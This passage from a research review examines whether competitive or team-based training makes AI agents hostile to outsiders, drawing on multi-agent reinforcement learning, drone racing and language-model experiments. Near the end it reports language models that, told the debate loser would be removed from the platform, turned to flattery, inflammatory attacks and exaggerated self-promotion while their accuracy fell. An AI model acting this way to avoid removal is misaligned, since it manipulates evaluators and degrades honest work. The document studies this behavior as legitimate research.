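This equals the reward for a kill. An agent with a long life ahead of it therefore had little to gain by killing its opponent immediately, and risked losing 100 in the fight. Fanti also concludes that the reward for a kill was too small to make early fights worthwhile.

#### Why agents attacked for no reward

At the low level, attacking carried no penalty, so training did not clearly discourage it. An untrained network chooses roughly at random, and because attacking is a yes-or-no choice, it would attack on about half of all steps. An agent that still did this after training could look determined to hit anyone nearby. In one of the medium free-for-all versions, agents kept using their weapon when nobody was in range but almost stopped when an opponent was. This fits the idea that attacks persist where they have no consequences.

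Some of the attacks may also have been useful, because an opponent competes for the items that restore health and may strike first. The attacks at the low level could therefore be leftover random behavior, competition or self-defense, and the experiment cannot separate these from spite.

The medium team games are harder to explain, because agents kept attacking at a level where lone agents had learned to stop. One likely reason is that when one of two opponents is killed, the survivor keeps its team in the game and the killer's team keeps earning rewards. Another reason, Fanti suggests, is that a teammate's death does not directly reduce the team's reward. Teams may therefore have tolerated careless members and had less need to learn to avoid fights.

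Researchers could separate these explanations by counting attacks when one team has two members left and the other has one. If agents attack because a kill usually doesn't end the game, the larger team should hold back against the last opponent. If they attack because a teammate can still earn reward after they die, the larger team should keep taking risks, while the lone survivor should become more careful.

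Poor training may also explain the attacks. In the low and medium team versions, rewards rose until about 4 million steps and then fell considerably. By the end, agents often scattered into different corners, sometimes outside the safe zone. Fanti suspects that they had learned to keep their distance because other agents were dangerous. The late decline alone can't explain the attacks, since agents also attacked opponents in range at 4 million steps. But training may have been too short for them to learn restraint. It lasted ten million steps, less than a ten-thousandth of the 115 billion that Shacklett and colleagues estimate for every stage of hide-and-seek.

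This study can't establish that sharing a reward makes agents more aggressive. Its descriptions of conduct come from watching games, and the kill counts are noisy. The low and medium levels differ in both the reward for being dead and the rule for ending the game, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. At the low level, only the team version had boxes in the room. A stronger experiment would change one of these things at a time and repeat the training with many random starting networks.

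### Drone racing: when the rival can no longer win

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, come closer to testing whether competitive behavior continues after the reward for it is removed. They trained two small drones to race each other in simulation and flew the trained policies on real drones. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its rival, and 50 for completing a lap first. It received small penalties for crashing and for rotating sharply. It received no reward for speed, overtaking or blocking.

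On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110, before penalties, while one that trails earns 6 × 5 = 30. This difference of 80 makes it worth taking risks to get ahead. But after the rival crashes, the remaining drone earns the leader's rewards at almost any speed, as long as it doesn't crash too.

The researchers compared how the same trained agent flew in these two situations:

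| Speed in meters per second | Rival still racing | Rival crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| At the final gate | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The drones also learned to block. In one race with real drones, the leader took a wide path into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. In NCSA's *Mastering the Art of the Game*, Loquercio describes blocking as pushing an opponent onto a worse path, and says that a drone flies slower after its opponent crashes because the win is then guaranteed.

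This is nearly a direct test because only the rival's ability to compete changed, while the network, the track and the reward rules stayed the same. The agent slowed down without any further training. It would have kept up its speed if racing had taught it to fly aggressively in all circumstances.

However, the speeds measure risk-taking, not harm. The agent can't block a crashed drone, so the absence of blocking doesn't show whether it would still block if it could. A better comparison would use a rival that keeps flying but can no longer affect the rewards, for example because the judges have disqualified it. The agent would have to be able to observe the disqualification and learn what it means. If it then kept forcing the rival into gates, its blocking would have continued after the reward for it had ended.

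The drone's policy also responds only to its current observations, so the drone could not retaliate for something that happened earlier in the race. It could still have learned to fly aggressively in general.

#### When learned behavior outlasts its payoff

The agent had probably met crashed rivals during training, and so had a chance to learn what earns reward in that situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had no such chance. It earned rewards for visiting places in the correct order. In training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow its partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that used the worst possible order. The agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe its own rewards.

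Following a partner harms nobody, but the same failure could also occur when an agent attacks opponents. An agent that has only faced active rivals might keep blocking a harmless one because its training never taught it to treat the two differently. The drone result is therefore good evidence that agents can learn when to stop competing, but much weaker evidence that they would stop in situations unlike their training.

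Wurman and colleagues describe a case in Gran Turismo that looks like needless aggression. When an opponent has a penalty coming and will soon have to slow down, a human driver may wait and then pass easily. Gran Turismo Sophy tried aggressively to pass anyway, probably because it had no information about the penalty. Its information about nearby cars consisted of their positions, velocities and accelerations.

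Without the reward for gaining ground on opponents, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk a collision by overtaking.

#### More drones, and agents that never competed

Agents can learn to race without taking more risks against a strong rival. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once and report in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that their agents kept consistent safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. Their reward has an adjustable setting for proximity to other drones, which affects the balance between speed and safety. A human pilot, a five-time Swiss champion, usually trailed the agents and took growing risks to catch up. In one-against-one races, the human completed an average of 53 percent of the course before crashing or finishing, while the agents completed all of it.

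For comparison, Geles and colleagues also tested agents that had trained alone and could not observe other drones. In more than 64,000 simulated races between four drones, these agents crashed most often, mainly into opponents. When four of them raced each other, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent. Agents that had trained against varied opponents had about half as many collisions.

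The agents that had trained alone did the most damage, even though they could not have learned hostility from competition. Competitive training can therefore reduce harm to opponents when a collision also harms the agent.

#### From one rival to a team of them

One-against-one racing is only indirect evidence about teams. A single crash removes all the competition in a duel, but in a race between two teams of two, the other rival would still be racing, so an agent would still have reason to fly fast and block. An agent with a shared reward might also slow a rival to help its teammate, even without improving its own position. If that teammate were certain to win, the agent's own aggression might stop increasing its reward while every rival was still flying, which cannot happen in a duel. Pasumarti and colleagues leave team racing to future work.

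## Groups outside two-team zero-sum games

In a two-team zero-sum game, every outsider is also an opponent, so researchers cannot tell whether belonging to a team is enough to make agents hostile to outsiders. They can test this better with groups that could gain by cooperating with each other, or in games with three or more players, where agents can choose their own allies.

### What parochial altruism means

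*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) defines altruism as benefiting fellow group members at a cost to oneself, and parochialism as hostility toward people outside one's own ethnic, racial or other group. A parochial altruist combines the two. Someone who attacks outsiders may die in the fight and loses the chance to trade with them, so an attack that benefits the rest of the group is also altruistic.

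To explain how such costly traits could have spread, Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of early human foragers, with 26 people per generation in each group. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or not. An altruist pays a cost c to produce a benefit b that all n members of the group share equally, where

b > c > b/n

The group gains from each contribution, but the contributor loses c − b/n. Parochial people also do worse in peacetime than tolerant ones, because only tolerant people benefit from contact with other groups.

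When two groups meet, the probability that the meeting turns hostile is

1 − t₁t₂

where t₁ and t₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups. If 80 percent of each group is tolerant, this is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Only parochial altruists fight, and the more unequal their shares in the two groups, the more likely a hostile meeting is to become a war. The winners' offspring then replace the dead.

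Most of the time, the simulated population consisted mainly of either parochial altruists or tolerant people who made no sacrifices for their group. Neither altruism nor parochialism could last without the other.

In this model, hostility to outsiders spread because groups with more fighters won wars. Group membership alone would not have spread it without conflict between groups.

In a zero-sum team game with a fully shared reward, helping a teammate to score and beating the other team both raise an agent's own reward. A team can therefore look self-sacrificing and fiercely hostile without being parochially altruistic in Choi and Bowles's sense, which requires that helping one's group and being hostile to outsiders both leave the individual worse off.

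### A choice between helping and harming

In *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2007) designed a game that separates the two halves of parochial altruism in people, the wish to help their own group and the wish to harm another. Each member of two groups receives some money and can keep it or contribute it to either of two pools. One pool helps the contributor's group, and the other does the same but also harms the opposing group. In an older version of the game, players could contribute only to the harmful pool, so a contribution could come from either wish.

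Suppose, for example, that each group has three members and that a coin is worth 2 points to a player who keeps it. The choices could then have these effects:

| What the player does with the coin | Player | Each of two groupmates | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the helping pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmful pool | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A player who contributes to either pool loses 1 point, and the group gets 3 points instead of 2. The only difference is that the harmful pool also takes 3 points from the outsiders. A contributor who places even a slightly negative weight on the outsiders' payoff would therefore choose the harmful pool, and one who places a slightly positive weight on it would choose the helping pool. A contributor who is indifferent to the outsiders' payoff would have no reason to prefer either.

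In the experiment, people contributed almost exclusively to the helping pool. When group members could talk before playing, they contributed more to that pool but not to the harmful one. This is good evidence that most of these players made sacrifices to help their own group. It is much weaker evidence about groups with a history of violence, because the experiment was a laboratory game about money.

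The same design would suit trained agents if it included a comparison group. An agent that has learned only from its team's reward earns the same from both pools, so its choice could depend on chance events in training. Researchers could train many agents in zero-sum team games, train others without opponents, and see which group used the harmful pool more. They could then slightly lower the reward from that pool to test whether any agents would give up reward to do harm.

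The experiments below show how trained agents with shared rewards treat outsiders who are not their opponents, although none of the experiments offers the agents this choice.

### Teams without opponents

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided agents into teams and gave each agent its team's average reward, but did not set the teams against each other. In one experiment, 30 agents played the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point, and its partner gained 2, 5 or 10 points, depending on the version of the game. Each agent could see which team its partner belonged to, but not which member it was.

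Suppose the benefit is 5. If an agent cooperates with a teammate, its team gains 5 points and loses 1. If it cooperates with an outsider, its team only loses 1, whatever the outsider does. In a single round, agents maximizing only their team's reward would therefore cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders for all three benefit values.

With five teams of six, the agents immediately learned to cooperate with their teammates. They defected against outsiders when the benefit was 2, but learned to cooperate with them too when it was 5. Other ways of dividing the agents into teams gave similar results when the benefit was 5 or 10.

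The agents thus treated outsiders better than their single-round rewards favored. Radke and colleagues suggest a parallel with the way people extend cooperation from relatives to other groups. The agents may also have had trouble detecting the gain from defecting among larger changes in reward that they did not cause. Defecting against an outsider saves the team 1 point, or one sixth of a point per member, while each member's reward changes by five sixths of a point depending on whether some other outsider cooperates with a teammate. With a benefit of 2, that change is only two sixths of a point, which would help explain why the agents did learn to defect in that version.

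Defection in this game only withholds help. In Radke and colleagues' other experiment, Cleanup, agents could punish each other with a beam, though they rarely did. The six agents, colored by team, earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a shared reward and a visible team color are not enough to make agents attack outsiders. However, the researchers did not report separately how often agents punished teammates and outsiders. Punishing also earned no apples, so the agents had little reason to learn it, but a test of team membership alone has to leave out any reward for harming outsiders.

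The six agents also earned more in total when divided into two teams of three or three teams of two than when all six shared one reward, and far more than when each kept its own. When all six shared a reward, typically four cleaned the river and two picked apples. When they were divided into smaller teams, two of the six cleaned and four picked, which was more productive.

The gains were not always equal. With three teams of two, one team picked apples while the other two cleaned. The picking team's own reward explains why it took advantage of the others without attacking them.

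*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) trained agents whose rewards mixed their own earnings, their team's average and the whole population's average. Some of these mixtures gave the population over 30 percent more reward than full sharing across the population did. Agents can therefore put extra weight on their own team and still raise the population's average reward, at least in games where cooperation creates something to share.

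### When outsiders all look alike

Favoritism can also come from what agents are able to perceive. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, simulated 1,000 individuals who belonged to one of two arbitrary groups and repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with ten neighbors. Each individual estimated from experience how its neighbors would respond to it, and cooperated if

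pb − c > qb

Here p is the estimated probability that a neighbor cooperates when the individual cooperates, q is the same probability when the individual defects, b is the benefit of receiving cooperation, and c is the cost of giving it. In the main simulation, b = 3 and c = 1, so an individual cooperates if p exceeds q by more than 1/3.

When individuals kept separate estimates for each neighbor, they cooperated about 84 percent of the time with members of both groups. Montrey and Shultz then removed their ability to tell members of the other group apart, so each individual kept a single estimate for all its neighbors in that group. Cooperation between the groups collapsed, while cooperation within them continued.

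The collapse began with single defections. If one outsider defected, the individual lowered its estimate for every outsider it knew and stopped cooperating with all of them. The outsiders who had not defected saw this as unprovoked and responded in the same way toward the individual's whole group. The result looked like a feud, although nobody in the simulation placed a negative value on anyone else's payoff.

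The agents in Radke and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma also could not tell individual outsiders apart, but they still learned to cooperate with outsiders when the benefit was 5 or 10. The two results may be compatible, because Montrey and Shultz found that a larger benefit relative to the cost reduced favoritism. Having more groups also reduced favoritism, since fewer neighbors then suffered for each defection.

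Agents trained in team games may be unable to tell their opponents apart. The combat agents of Hawili and colleagues, for example, can identify others only as allies or enemies. This loses little in their two-team game, because every enemy has the same interests. In a game where some outsiders cooperate and others do not, an agent with such limited information might punish all of them for what one did, even if it had no general hostility toward outsiders.

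### Agents that choose their own allies

In the studies so far, the designers decided who belonged to which group. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) let agents form their own groups. Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek study the year before, argued that the real world is neither zero-sum nor made up of fixed teams.

At the start of every training game, the method divides the agents into random groups, some of which may have only one member. Each agent's reward becomes a weighted average of its own earnings and those of its groupmates, with random weights that are never negative. An agent's reward might, for instance, be 0.7 times its own earnings plus 0.3 times a partner's. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, so it often has to work out from others' behavior who is on its side. After training, Baker tested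 the agents in games where each was rewarded only for its own earnings.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary selfish learners ended up always defecting. Baker's agents cooperated with each other and defected more against an opponent that always defected. In a three-player version, they also treated a stranger according to how it had behaved toward others. An agent that had watched a consistent defector but never played against it usually defected when they first met.

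These agents judged others by what they did. But when Baker trained agents in fixed-reward teams, with equal sharing and no uncertainty about who was on whose side, the agents never learned to reciprocate. OpenAI Five's final training and the hide-and-seek games also used equal sharing, and it was always clear who the opponents were. Agents from those games may therefore have had little reason to learn how to respond to a cooperative outsider, and might treat one badly through inexperience.

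#### Two against one over food

Baker also tested team formation in a simulated physical world called Oasis. Three agents each earn 1 point for every step they stay alive and lose many points when they die. They can attack each other, and they can eat to restore their health, but there is only enough food for two. An agent that dies returns at the edge of the arena after 100 steps.

Selfish learners fought without forming stable alliances, and deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three agents. With agents trained using Baker's method, a single agent accounted for up to 90 percent of the deaths in a game, while the other two had learned to work together and largely keep it away from the food.

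This is the closest any of these trained agents came to turning on an outsider as a group without being told who the outsider was. But the shortage of food explains it. Two agents could eat well only if the third did not, so they earned reward by shutting it out. Total deaths were also lower than among the selfish learners, so the alliance reduced overall harm while concentrating it on one victim.

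A simple test for excess harm would be to add enough food for all three agents, give them time to learn about the change, and see whether the pair still attacked the third. Oasis shows that competition for a scarce resource can create an outsider, but without such a test it does not show that having an outsider creates hostility.

Baker also reports, without giving details, that agents in later experiments learned to keep track of reputations more reliably when some agents' training rewards put a negative weight on others' earnings. Designers may therefore have a practical reason to build spite into training, even if they want agents that cooperate.

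#### Alliances that leave someone out

In zero-sum games with more than two players, ordinary learners often fail to form alliances. Hughes and colleagues studied this in a game called Gifting, in which three players each start with five chips of their own color. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

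If all three players throw their chips away, each gets a third of the prize. If two players give each other their chips, they get half each and the third player gets nothing. But giving is risky, because if one player gives away a chip and the others throw all of theirs away, the player who received it wins the whole prize.

Independent learners quickly stopped giving and settled for a three-way draw. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied a second player's moves, the second player learned to give, because the program always gave back. Those two then shared the prize, and the third player got nothing.

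The researchers also let players propose binding contracts, such as an exchange of chips. When only two of the three learners could make contracts, those two consistently shut out the third. When all three could, they competed to get into a deal, and their rewards fluctuated.

An alliance in this game earned both allies more than a three-way draw, so they had reason to exclude the third player without any hostility toward it. The loser was whichever player could not offer a reliable exchange. Independent learners would have earned more by allying against one player, but they failed to do so because they could not rely on an ally.

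### Language models and arbitrary groups

In the studies of language models below, researchers told the models about a group or a competition in a prompt rather than training them in a team game. These models have also learned from human writing, which includes many accounts of group conflict, so if they favor their own group, they may be reproducing a human pattern.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of a classic psychological experiment on language-model agents. They told 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, that they were students at the same school, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each agent repeatedly divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In the relevant tables, one student belonged to the agent's own group and the other did not. Column 1 favored the agent's own group most,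 and column 7 treated both students equally.

For each point the agent's own group gained, the other group lost roughly two points in "double-penalty" tables, one point in "equal-penalty" tables, and half a point in "half-penalty" tables.

| Table | Column 1: own group, other group | Column 7: own group, other group | Average choice if the others are AI agents | Average choice if the others are human |
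|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12, −21 | 0, 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 18, 6 | 12, 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 19, −14 | −2, −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns close to 7 on average. A meaningless label was therefore enough to make them favor their own group over another group of AI agents. Radke and colleagues' Cleanup experiment showed no comparable favoritism, as agents with visible team colors rarely punished anyone.

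Wang and colleagues describe this as both favoring one's own group and disadvantaging the other. Their tables cannot separate the two, because any choice that gave more to one student gave less to the other. Halevy and colleagues' game avoids this problem by including a way to help one's own group without harming outsiders.

The differences between the tables fit favoritism limited by some concern for the total or for fairness better than they fit a wish to do harm. An agent that wanted to hurt the other group, or that cared only about its own, would choose column 1 every time. The agents were least biased in the double-penalty tables, where favoring their own group did the most damage for each point gained. In the half-penalty tables, column 1 also raised the two students' combined score from −4 to 5, which was a reason to choose it regardless of group.

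However, an average can hide differences between agents, and some may have chosen column 1 even when it was very destructive. The prompt also told agents that their results depended on how others allocated points to them. An agent might have favored its own group because it expected the same in return, even though the allocations were anonymous.

The bias disappeared when the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm for treating people, which applies only while the model believes the others are human. No real people received points, so the result shows how the model responded to a description. It is still evidence against the idea that the model is hostile to every group it doesn't belong to.

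### When a prompt sets groups against each other

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) added competition between groups. Six copies of the same small language model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under one of three conditions. In the first, agents had no teams and were prompted to seek the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other and sought the highest team score. In the third, agents played against teammates and outsiders, and sought both high personal and high team scores.

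These are the shares of moves on which the agents cooperated:

| Model | No teams | Outsiders only | Teammates and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14b | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The first two columns show that, once the agents had a team, Phi4 cooperated less with outsiders than it had with players in general, Qwen3 cooperated about as much, and Cogito cooperated more. Telling models that they were in a team competition therefore did not reliably make them harsher toward the other team. Cogito also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may have cooperated more partly because it understood the game poorly.

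Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the third condition, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. The instructions explain this behavior, although it looks like parochial altruism. Two teammates who cooperate earn their team 6 points per round, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Against an outsider, defecting always improves the team's score relative to the other team's. An agent that follows its instructions well will therefore cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders.

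The first moves of each match are harder to explain this way, because the prompt did not include the opponent's identity or group until after the first round. Qwen3 and Phi4 still cooperated more often on these moves in the third condition than in the other two, so some of their tendency to cooperate with teammates may have extended to players who could have been outsiders. The models may also have cooperated because an unknown opponent could be a teammate, which was not possible in the second condition.

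#### Debates for survival

Competition can make language models hostile even without groups. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time debate a question together: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In one version, the researchers told the models that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model then rated the debaters for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own work, and attacks on the others, with higher scores meaning more of this behavior.

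| Task | Ordinary debate | Debate for survival | Debate for survival with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hard-to-find fact | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Answering an open research question | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Writing a persuasive essay | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The quality of the work also fell, with the factual accuracy score on the persuasive essays dropping from 0.50 to 0.26. The fair judge, another model that commented on the content of each answer after every round, reduced hostility on all three tasks.

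Some of this behavior may have been an attempt to follow the instructions. A debater could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, so it had a reason to praise its own work. Belittling the other debaters is more likely to be excess harm, because it should not impress an evaluator who cares about the answer. But the models had not practiced this game and could not learn what the evaluator rewarded, so they may have misjudged what would help them win.

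After each debate, the researchers told every debater once that it had won and once that it had lost, and each time asked what it thought of the others. When told they had won, three of the four models praised their rivals in about 95 percent of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro criticized them in about 60 percent. When told they had lost, all four models praised their rivals in more than 90 percent of cases.

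For most of the models, the hostility largely stopped when the contest ended. This is weak evidence about their attitudes, because a model can answer a questionnaire politely without giving anything up. A better follow-up would give the debaters a new task in which they could help or obstruct their former rivals, with no prize at stake.

Even that would test only the effect of a prompt, since none of these three studies changed the models' networks. Researchers would have to train a language model by self-play in a competitive game, and then compare it with an unmodified copy on a cooperative task, to find out what competition itself teaches it. Wang and colleagues' point tables could serve as that task if they included a column that helped the model's own group and left the other group's points unchanged.
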